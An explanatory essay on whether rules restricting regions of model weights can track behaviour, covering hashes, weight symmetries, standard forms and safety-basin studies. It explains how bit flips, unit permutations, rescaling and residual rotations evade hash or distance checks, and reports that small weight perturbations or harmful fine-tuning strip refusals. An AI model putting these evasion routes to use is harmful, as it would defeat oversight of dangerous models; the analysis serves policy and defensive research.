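# Restricting a region of model weights: why weight values do not pin down behaviour, and what a behaviour-based region would need

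## What does it mean to restrict a region of model weights?

The weights of a neural network, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. A large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the fixed plan of how the network's units connect and what each unit calculates. Weights and architecture together are the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in discussing US export rules. Anyone who has both can run the model, and editing the weights may change what it does.

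Restricting a region of weights means picking out a set of possible weight values and attaching a rule to it. The rule might ban wide distribution of any model in the set, control its export or require a licence for access. *Policy Approaches*, from the US government agency NTIA, lists all three among its options. A developer might instead require every update to stay inside a set already known to be safe. Such rules are appealing because an inspector can open a file of weights but cannot test a model's behaviour on every possible prompt.

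In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). MacCarthy, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), argues that governments must find a way to restrict dangerous open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a method would also be useful to developers who update deployed models, because they need to know which changes keep a model within what they tested.

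### From a list of numbers to a behaviour

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the usual formula for a single unit of a network, A_i = σ(b_i + Σ_j w_ij A_j). To compute its activation A_i, unit i multiplies the activation A_j of each unit that feeds into it by a weight w_ij, adds the results and a constant b_i (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ to the sum. One common σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

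Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. For the inputs (1, 1) the sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5, so the unit outputs 1.5. For the inputs (1, 3) the sum is −0.5, so it outputs 0. Changing the second weight from −1 to 0 raises the output for (1, 3) from 0 to 2.5, so the unit computes a different function with the same architecture.

The bias counts as a weight too, so this tiny network has three weights, θ = (2, −1, 0.5). They are the coordinates of a point in the network's three-dimensional weight space, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the set of all possible weight values. A model with a billion weights has a weight space of a billion dimensions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) writes the network as a function f that takes a point θ in weight space and an input x and returns an output.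 With θ fixed, f becomes an ordinary function from inputs to outputs, written f_θ. In a language model, f_θ takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Drawing from those probabilities repeatedly produces the text that a user sees.

The weight-behaviour mapping takes a model's weights θ to the function f_θ that they compute. Running the model easily shows how given weights behave, but finding all the weights that produce a given behaviour is much harder, because many different settings can compute exactly the same function. This causes most of the difficulty in restricting a region of weights, since the restriction applies to weights but is meant to prevent harm from the model's behaviour.

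Each architecture also has its own weight space. If the network above had one more unit, its weights would no longer fit in three dimensions. A region defined in one architecture's weight space therefore contains no models of any other architecture, even if the two behave identically.

### How people change weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It adds a change ΔW to each weight matrix W (a table of the weights between two layers), and the person doing it decides which weights can change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats training every weight as a special case of a more general method that updates a chosen subset and freezes the rest. Its experiments with that method update only one type of layer.

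LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers than the full weight matrix contains. *LoRA* (2021) keeps the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is far smaller than d or k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. A full square matrix of that size holds about 16.8 million weights, while the two thin matrices hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

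B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first. After training, the product of B and A is added to the frozen matrix. This product generally has no zeros, so nearly all of the 16.8 million weights shift a little, although only 65,536 numbers determine the pattern of those shifts.

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest value on a short list. If the list runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.1260. Almost every weight changes, but by no more than half a step.

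Distillation does not change the original weights. Someone sends a trained model, the teacher, a very large number of questions and trains a new model, the student, on the answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026) stress in *Training Leaves Traces* that a student that starts from fresh weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, even if it copies the teacher's outputs perfectly. The student may also have a different architecture, in which case there is no distance between the two sets of weights to measure.

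*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of how far these operations disturb a model. It tracks models by their "refusal vectors", internal patterns connected with refusing a request. Across seven base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, quantisation disturbed this signature least, followed by LoRA adapters, ordinary fine-tuning, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. The models remained recognisable after all four, but distillation weakened the signature badly. The study measured one internal pattern rather than the weights themselves, although the order is roughly what the mechanics would suggest.

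### Five candidate restrictions

The narrowest restriction covers one exact file, identified by its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and two different files practically never produce the same string. For example, the file of NVIDIA's model parakeet-tdt-0.6b-v2 has a hash that begins d99e3995, according to *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, a user's feature request on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Such restrictions are already in use. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Progress Reports* mention a list of hashes for blocking problematic models, and a database that Civitai, a model-hosting platform, uses to stop users from re-uploading models it has removed on child-safety grounds.

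A somewhat wider region is a ball around forbidden weights θ∗, containing every θ whose distance from θ∗ is at most r (‖θ − θ∗‖ ≤ r). The distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The restriction therefore covers any alteration of θ∗ up to size r, however it is spread across the weights. For example, changing one weight by 1 gives the same distance as changing a million weights by 0.001 each.

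A restriction can also list particular weights, or particular directions in weight space (fixed combinations of weights), and constrain only those. It might forbid any model in which a thousand listed weights have certain values. The other billions of weights can take any value, so this set extends much further than a ball. Such a restriction makes sense only if the behaviour depends on the listed weights, and fine-tuning a different part of the network never moves a model into or out of the set.

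Restriction by descent covers every model made from θ∗ by any sequence of fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or similar changes. Strictly speaking, this is not a region of weight space, because whether a model is covered depends on how it was made. Enough further training could move a model from θ∗ to almost any point, and training from a different start could in principle reach the same point, producing two models with identical weights, only one of which descends from θ∗.

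The widest candidate is the behaviour region, which contains all weights whose function behaves in a given way. An example is every θ for which f_θ produces working exploit code for more than a certain share of a set of test requests. The region is defined only if the behaviour is specified precisely enough to determine whether a function meets the specification.

The five run roughly from narrow to wide, but the wider ones do not always contain the narrower ones. For example, a restriction by descent covers a descendant of θ∗ that has lost the dangerous ability, even though that model lies outside the behaviour region. It does not cover a distilled copy that has kept the ability, which lies inside the behaviour region.

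### Four tests

A restriction should cover every weight setting with the unwanted behaviour and spare the others. These aims conflict, since a ban on the whole of weight space would cover all the unwanted settings but also rule out every other one. Model fingerprints, which are compact signatures for recognising copies of a model, face the same trade-off. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that transforming a model can disrupt fingerprints taken from its parameters, so copies are missed, while fingerprints taken from internal representations may make unrelated models look highly similar, which causes false alarms.

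Both questions assume that somebody has already specified the unwanted behaviour. Even a ball or a hash has to be judged against a behaviour region, because it is an attempt to approximate one. The behaviour region itself passes both tests by definition, so the difficulty lies in a third question: can anyone test whether given weights belong to the set? Checking a hash takes one pass over the file, and checking a ball takes one subtraction per weight, plus access to both sets of weights. Checking a behaviour region requires establishing something about what a function does on inputs that nobody has tried.

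The last question is how easily someone can modify a model so that it leaves the restricted set but keeps the dangerous behaviour. This differs from coverage, because a restriction can miss many dangerous settings and still be useful if those settings are hard to reach. For example, restricting the descendants of θ∗ does not stop a rival from training an equally dangerous model from scratch, but that takes far more compute than a LoRA run. Some modifications to open-weight models are very easy. MacCarthy notes that removing a model's safety controls can take minutes.

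### One bit is enough to defeat a hash

Suppose a model stores its weights as 32-bit numbers, and one of them is 0.5. Flipping the last bit of that weight changes it to 0.50000006. For an input activation of 1, this changes the unit's sum by 0.00000006, which rounding in later steps will often remove. The model is the same for practical purposes, but on average half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash change.

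The same is true of every other weight. People routinely convert models from 32-bit to 16-bit storage, which discards half the bits of every weight, and still treat the result as the same model. For a model with a billion weights, changing only the last bit of each weight can produce 2 to the power of one billion near-identical files, and a blocklist would need an entry for every one. Saving the same weights in another file format also gives a new hash, without changing the model.

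The hash does very well on two of the tests and fails the other two. It restricts no other model, and checking it is quick and doesn't require running the model. But it covers almost none of the dangerous settings, and flipping a single bit defeats it. As Thakur and Khoury write, "Hashes fail after any weight change." Hashes are still useful when no opponent is willing to alter the file. Civitai's database can stop a user from uploading an unaltered copy of a removed file, and a developer can use a hash to confirm that the deployed file is exactly the one that was tested.

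The obvious fix is to tolerate small differences. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) aims for a hash that does this for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. The distance between two hashes should stay below a threshold τ when one model is a pirated copy of the other, even after fine-tuning or pruning (the deletion of some weights), and should exceed τ when the models are unrelated. This is the same idea as the ball, but with distance measured between hashes instead of weights. It works while the copy stays close to its source. Thakur and Khoury found that simple comparisons of weights identified a model's descendants in clean cases, but lost the margin separating them from other models, or failed outright, once the experimenters rewrote the weights in ways that left the function unchanged.

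## How many different weight settings compute exactly the same function?

The rewriting that made these comparisons fail is easy to do, and a network with six weights is enough to show how it works. The network computes f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has one input, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(x), with input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 2. The second computes ReLU(1 − x), with input weight −1, bias 1 and output weight 3. Listing the six numbers in that order gives θ = (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 3). For x = 10, the units output 10 and 0, so f(10) = 2·10 + 3·0 = 20.

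Swapping the two units gives the list (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). The network now adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so its output is the same for every x. But all six weights have changed, and the distance between the two lists is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √12, or about 3.46, which is large for vectors of length 4.

Rescaling can move the weights much further. Multiplying the input weight and bias of the ReLU(x) unit by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). With c = 100, the list becomes (100, 0, 0.02, −1, 1, 3), which is about 99 away from θ, and this distance grows without limit as c increases.

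Raising θ's output weight of 2 to 2.1 moves the setting by only 0.1, but f(10) rises from 20 to 21. Any restriction that covers a ball around θ is awkward because the ball needs a radius of 3.46 to reach the swapped copy, and a ball of that size also contains the setting in which the same output weight is −1 and f(10) = −10.

This network is small enough that we can find all its two-unit equivalents from the graph of f. The graph has slope −3 to the left of 0, slope −1 between 0 and 1, and slope 2 to the right of 1. A ReLU unit can bend the graph at only one point, so one unit must produce the bend at 0, where the slope rises by 2, and the other the bend at 1, where it rises by 3. The slope of −3 on the far left determines which side of its bend each unit is active on. Only the order of the units and their positive scales, c₁ and c₂, remain free. Every equivalent setting has the form (c₁,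 0, 2/c₁, −c₂, c₂, 3/c₂), or the same list with its two halves swapped. These settings form two separate, unbounded curved sheets in the six-dimensional weight space. Four dimensions affect the function by changing the position and size of each bend, and the other two, the scales, do not affect it.

### Symmetries of ordinary layers

A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the computed function unchanged. The orbit of a weight setting θ is the set of all settings that symmetries can turn it into.

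Two successive layers of an ordinary network compute W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and b₁ are the input weights and biases of the hidden units and W₂ contains their output weights. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives a general recipe for finding symmetries. If applying an invertible matrix g just before σ has the same effect as applying a matrix ρ(g) just after it, so that σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z), then replacing W₁ with gW₁, b₁ with gb₁ and W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because the change to W₂ cancels the other two. Which matrices qualify depends on σ.

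If all the hidden units use the same σ, g can be any permutation matrix P, which reorders the units. The weights (W₁, b₁, W₂) become (PW₁, Pb₁, W₂P⁻¹). With ReLU, g can also be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one scale for each unit. A negative scale changes the function. For example, a scale of −1 would turn the first term of the toy network into −2·ReLU(−x), which is 0 instead of 20 at x = 10. *Swap and Scale*, an introductory post on these two symmetries, incorrectly allows any non-zero scale.

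Some older networks use the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weights doesn't change the function the network computes. A tanh layer with h units therefore has 2^h equivalent sign patterns for each ordering of its units.

Many current language models use SwiGLU layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers. One is a weighted sum computed with the "up" weights, and the other is a weighted sum computed with the "gate" weights and then passed through a curved function. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that scaling the gate weights has no simple compensation, because the curved function's output does not scale in proportion to its input. However, multiplying the up weights by c and dividing the "down" weights (the unit's output weights) by c leaves the layer's function unchanged,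 even when c is negative.

Permuting a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and a layer with h units has h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 orderings. For 14,336 hidden units, a realistic width for a language model, that is about 10^53,363 orderings. In a model with 32 such layers, the units in each layer can be reordered independently, which gives about 10^1,700,000 arrangements. Unless two units are identical, each arrangement is a different file with a different hash.

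### Symmetries of transformers

Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, have additional symmetries in their attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or word fragments). Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies one token's vector, x_m, by a query matrix W_Q and another's, x_n, by a key matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the results as a score. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions, which the head uses to average the tokens' value vectors, x_nW_V. An output matrix W_O converts the average into a form the rest of the model can use.

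The attention score equals x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, up to a constant, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. In a head of dimension 1, for example, we can double one matrix and halve the other. Similarly, W_V N and N⁻¹ W_O can replace W_V and W_O for any invertible N. In a head of dimension d, M and N each contain d² free numbers. The heads can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their contributions.

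*Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) shows that the gradient, the direction plain gradient descent follows, is always perpendicular to the directions of the query-key symmetry. Training in small steps therefore does not tend to move the weights along the orbit, but a person can move them to any point on it with a few matrix multiplications.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use to represent the distance between tokens, removes most of the freedom in M. It inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices, so the score becomes x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ. M now cancels only if it commutes with the rotation (gives the same result in either order) for every distance m − n. R splits the head's dimensions into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, so M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d in total instead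 of d², which is 128 instead of 16,384 for d = 128. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that no other query-key freedom remains, under conditions that almost all weights meet. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, found the same limit. RoPE does not affect the value and output matrices.

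Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further because the query heads in a group share one key head and one value head, so they must all use the same M. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the query-key count for a layer with both features as G·D, where G is the number of groups and D is the head dimension. For a layer with H heads and neither feature, the count is H·D². With 32 heads, 8 groups and a head dimension of 128, the two features reduce the count from 524,288 free numbers to 1,024.

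The value and output matrices of that layer still have 8 × 128² = 131,072. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate them so that quantisation does less damage, and leaves the query and key matrices alone because RoPE permits too few rotations to help. So engineers have reasons to move a model along its orbit that are unrelated to evading a restriction.

Another symmetry involves the whole model at once. Transformers keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating this vector throughout the model leaves the function unchanged if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes it. The rotation must also be compatible with the normalisation step before each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which no rotation changes, so any rotation works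 once the step's learned scale factors are merged into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) allows only rotations that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

For a stream of dimension 4,096 with RMSNorm, the rotation has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 independent numbers, about 8.4 million. The rotation changes nearly every weight in the model. After a random rotation, the new matrices are typically about as far from the old ones as unrelated matrices of the same size.

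van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, or 1.3% of its weights. The attention heads account for 12 layers × 12 heads × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 of these, and the rotation for the other 293,761. Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a model of 110 million weights fits the attention part. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop gives 201 million, but this ignores RoPE. That model has 80 layers of 64 heads with dimension 128, so RoPE cuts the query-key part from about 84 million to 0.66 million, and the total to about 118 million.

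Either way, only a small share of the dimensions is redundant. But that share measures how many directions are free, not how far the weights can move along them.

### Exact in theory, rounded in practice

All these equalities are exact for real numbers, but computers round. Scaling a unit of the toy network by c = 2 causes no error, because doubling and halving are exact in binary. With c = 3 the output weight becomes 2/3, which the computer has to round. Reordering thousands of units changes the order in which the computer adds their outputs, which can alter the last digits of the sum. The number format also limits how far the weights can move. The largest number in 16-bit half precision is 65,504, so c = 100,000 would not fit.

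Wang and Wang tested weight transformations on trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The transformations they list as valid preserved the outputs to machine precision, while others produced large errors. Storing the transformed weights at much lower precision would add larger rounding errors, so the copy would only approximately match the original.

### When the list of symmetries is complete

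A complete list of symmetries would help anyone drafting a restriction. If the known symmetries could turn any weight setting into every other setting that computes the same function, a restriction that accounted for them would cover every exact copy within that architecture. Mathematicians call such weights identifiable up to those symmetries.

In 1992, Sussmann proved that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer and the same number of units compute the same function only if exchanging units and flipping signs turns one into the other. A network is irreducible if no smaller network computes the same function. A tanh network with two hidden units therefore normally has 2² × 2! = 8 equivalent settings, including its own. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), this holds for almost all weights.

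*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* contains a version of this result for deep tanh networks. It requires, for example, that no bias is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Kůrková and Kainen proved a related result in 1994 for activation functions that level off towards a constant.

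The result for ReLU, which does not level off for large inputs, is weaker. For every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* constructs a network whose only equivalents come from permutation and positive scaling. So no other transformation preserves the function for all weights in these architectures, but particular ReLU networks may still have extra equivalents.

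*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves that, for attention without RoPE, two weight settings compute the same function only if some matrices M and N and a reordering of the heads turn one into the other. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. In practice, randomly initialised weights meet both conditions.

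This theorem covers a single attention layer, but a restriction would apply to an entire model. Wang and Wang extend their result to whole transformers by combining the symmetries of the separate layers, each of which can change independently of the others. This combination omits some symmetries if the model's residual stream can be rotated, because the rotation has to change all the layers together. Tran, Bui and colleagues knew of no complete description that covers the layers of a deep model jointly.

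### When there are more

Spare units are the simplest source of additional equivalent weight settings. If we add a third unit with output weight 0 to the toy network, its input weight and bias can take any values, because the unit adds nothing to the output. If they match those of the ReLU(x) unit, the output weight of 2 can also be split between the two units in any proportion, such as 0.7 and 1.3.

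With a spare unit, we can swap the other two gradually without ever changing the function. Call the ReLU(x) unit A, the ReLU(1 − x) unit B and the spare unit C. We first set C's input weights equal to A's and shift the output weight of 2 from A to C. A is now idle, so we can set its input weights equal to B's and then shift the output weight of 3 from B to A. B is then idle, so we can move ReLU(x) from C to B in the same way. A and B have now traded places. The two sheets, which were disconnected in the original network, are now parts of one connected set. According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, one extra unit per layer has the same effect in minimal tanh networks.

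ReLU networks can have further equivalents even when no unit is idle. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, reversing the signs of a unit's input weight and bias leaves a linear term, and the linear terms of several units can cancel. For example, reversing all three units in 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 3) leaves 2x + 3(1 − x) + (x − 3) = 0. The network therefore computes the same function as 2·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(3 − x), although no permutation or positive scaling turns one into the other.

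*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of cancellation in its list of symmetries. It also gives an exact test of equivalence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The test separates the bends in each network's function from the linear part that remains. Two networks are equivalent if both parts agree, however many units each network uses. In this form, the original toy network is |x| + 1.5·|x − 1| + 1.5 − 0.5x, where the first two terms give the bends and the rest is the linear part.

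Other equivalences involve several layers. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are equal for every x, but the first needs two hidden layers and the second needs only one. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, completely describe such cases for inputs between 0 and 1. They translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. Apart from some degenerate networks, two ReLU networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of the logic turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. The two networks can have different architectures, so an equivalent copy may lie in a different weight space.

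*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimates how common the extra, or "hidden", symmetries are by testing 5,000 random weight settings for each of many architectures. For each setting, it measures the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function (four for the toy network). A network has hidden symmetries if its functional dimension is lower than the number of weights minus the number of free scales. Hidden symmetries became rarer as the networks got wider and more common as they got deeper. The networks were small and untrained, so the result gives only a rough idea of what to expect in a trained language model.

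Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that the functional dimension can differ even between settings that compute the same function. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1. Raising b by 0.1 changes the output to 0.1 if b was 0, but leaves it at zero if b was −1. The same small weight change can therefore alter one model's behaviour more than another's, even if the two models behaved identically before the change.

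*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that searches for symmetries automatically. Many of those it finds preserve the output only on chosen inputs. In the toy network, changing the bias of the ReLU(x) unit from 0 to 10 and its output weight from 2 to 1 keeps f(10) at 20 but raises f(0) from 3 to 13. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the learned changes kept the outputs on one 16-token text nearly constant, with about 129 times less drift than random changes of similar size caused. These changes do not produce exact copies, because the model may behave differently on other text. For most architectures, nobody yet knows whether the list of exact symmetries is complete.

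### Can a standard form remove the symmetries?

An inspector could try to undo the symmetries before comparing weights. For the toy network, the inspector could rescale each unit until its input weight is 1 or −1, then list the units by output weight, largest first. The original θ, the swapped copy and the copy with c = 100 all become (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2). After rounding to absorb numerical error, a hash of this standard form would be the same for all three.

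The standard form also gives distances a more consistent meaning. In the copy with c = 100, raising the first unit's output weight by 0.1 changes f(10) by 100 instead of 1. Balls of the same radius therefore contain very different functions depending on where in the orbit they are centred. The standard form removes most of this difference. The change that shifts f(10) by 100 becomes a move of about 9.6, while the one that shifts it by 1 stays at 0.1. The first move is larger because the unit's rescaled output weight rises from 2 to 12, which also puts the unit first in the list.

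For attention layers without RoPE, an inspector can compare each head's products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which do not depend on M and N. *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) develops faster ways to compute such invariants and tests them on models with 4 to 24 heads. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) studies the space obtained by treating all weight settings related by the attention symmetries as a single point. This space is smooth for typical weights, which makes it a more natural place to draw a region than the original weight space.

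Sorting is less reliable when the weights contain noise. If the toy network's output weights were 2.99 and 3 instead of 2 and 3, the ReLU(1 − x) unit would still come first. Raising 2.99 to 3.01 reverses the order, so a change of 0.02 in one weight moves the standard form by about 3.16. Near-ties are unavoidable in a layer with 14,336 units. If the inspector sorts the units by a quantity between 0 and 1, neighbours are on average only 0.00007 apart, and ordinary quantisation can swap many of them. The inspector can avoid sorting by matching the units of two models directly, but this requires a reference model.

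A standard form also removes only the symmetries that its designer accounted for. Adding one idle unit to the toy network lengthens its standard form from six numbers to nine, unless the procedure also detects and deletes idle units. Someone who wants to avoid detection needs only one transformation that the inspector did not anticipate.

Fine-tuned copies are a bigger problem because they compute a different function from the original. Even if a standard form removed all of van Nierop's redundant dimensions from GPT-2, 98.7% of the dimensions would remain, and fine-tuning can change the model in any of them. In the toy network, raising the output weight from 2 to 2.1 gives the standard form (−1, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2.1), which has a different hash. An inspector who wants to count this network as a copy has to decide how much the function may change before it becomes a different model.

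## How far can weights move without changing behaviour?

The simplest way to decide whether a fine-tuned copy counts as the same model is to choose a test and check whether the copy's score stays within a chosen tolerance of the original's. A copy can pass even though its function has changed. A basin is a neighbourhood of a model's weights within which such a score stays nearly constant. If basins were round and had a predictable size, a ball of the right radius would cover the near-copies that a list of exact symmetries leaves out.

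### Adding random noise to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, described a "safety basin" in the open chat models LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They picked a random direction in weight space and scaled it so that a step of 1 would change each layer by the length of that layer's weight vector. At steps between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and counted how many it failed to refuse. The models stayed as safe as before close to the original weights, but further out their safety collapsed abruptly. At −0.25, LLaMA2 still wrote fluently but began a tutorial on creating computer viruses, which the original had refused to write. At +0.25, in the opposite direction, it still refused, so the edge of the basin can be closer on one side than on the other.

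The width of the basin also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin over the altered models to get a score out of 100. For one version of Mistral-7B, removing the default system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) cut this score from 74 to 21. Jailbreak prompts, written to get past a model's refusals, were very sensitive to noise in the weights, and some slightly altered models resisted them much better than the original did. Safety can therefore vary little across a small region of weight space when requests are plain, but vary sharply across the same region when they are jailbreaks.

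Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this to other abilities in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, with one benchmark for each. They changed each model's weights from θ to θ + αδ, where each component of δ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single weight typically changes by about α, and a model with d weights moves a total distance of about α√d. For 7 billion weights and α = 0.001, that distance is about 84.

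Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to α = 0.001. Its scores of 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge stayed the same up to 0.0015. Its coding score declined slowly from 0.88 to 0.80 at α = 0.003, then fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and that later training creates basins nearby for specific abilities. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the basic one, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower, so a radius that suits one model may be wrong for another of similar size.

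Basins also grow with model size. Of six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. If that width is in units of α, the distance to the edge is about four times as large in the 32-billion model, because it also has more weights to change. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion LLaMA2 model than in the 7-billion one.

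Training can widen a basin too. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model while adding noise to its weights at every step. Applying noise with α = 0.035 after training raised this model's loss (prediction error) from 3.11 to 3.52, while the same noise raised the loss of a normally trained model from 3.05 to 7.41.

The two studies disagree about abilities other than safety. Peng and colleagues saw these decline gradually, without a flat region. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the choice of measure: their own curves were also smooth when they scored the probabilities a model gave to answers, and became flat only when they marked each answer right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring misses small losses of confidence, which creates some of the flatness. Outputs also change inside the basin. When Chen and colleagues asked altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government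 database, the versions worded their replies differently, but all refused.

These plots show only a few directions, which may not be typical. Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples and concluded, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen's safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their table of scores, where safety is constant only up to 0.001, and elsewhere they give 0.003 and 0.03 for what seems to be the same basin. The test is therefore better evidence that most directions behave alike than of how far the basin extends.

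### The worst directions

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction by starting from some δ and repeatedly adjusting it to increase the harm, while keeping its length equal to that of the random noise. Along the directions they found, every ability of all three models collapsed at the smallest step they tested.

This is compatible with the flat basins because a random direction in billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with α = 0.003 has a total length of 251, but it typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any given direction. Tests with random noise can therefore fail to detect even an extremely steep direction.

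Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Qwen's developers made a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B by training it further on data similar to the original. The weights of the two models are a distance of 152 apart, and along the line between them the scores changed much as they did under random noise. Training on Alpaca, an instruction dataset that differs more from the original data, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Fine-tuning on AdvBench's harmful examples moved the weights only 0.071, yet safety dropped quickly in that direction while the other abilities lasted.

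Chen and colleagues state that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, whose radius they give as 251. But one model in their list, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lies outside that radius, at a distance of 359 from its starting point.

### A guarantee that covers every direction

Noise can also provide a guarantee against the worst directions, through a technique called randomised smoothing. Each time the model runs, software adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The expected score is therefore an average over a distribution of weight settings centred on θ. If fine-tuning moves the centre by much less than σ, the old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so the average can change only slightly, even if the score varies abruptly between nearby weight settings.

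Let p be the noisy model's score before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues adapt a known theorem to show that the noisy model's score afterwards is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, a move of D = 0.003 leaves a score of at least Φ(0.28), or 0.61. For D = 0.01, the guarantee is only Φ(−2.05), or 0.02, which is practically nothing.

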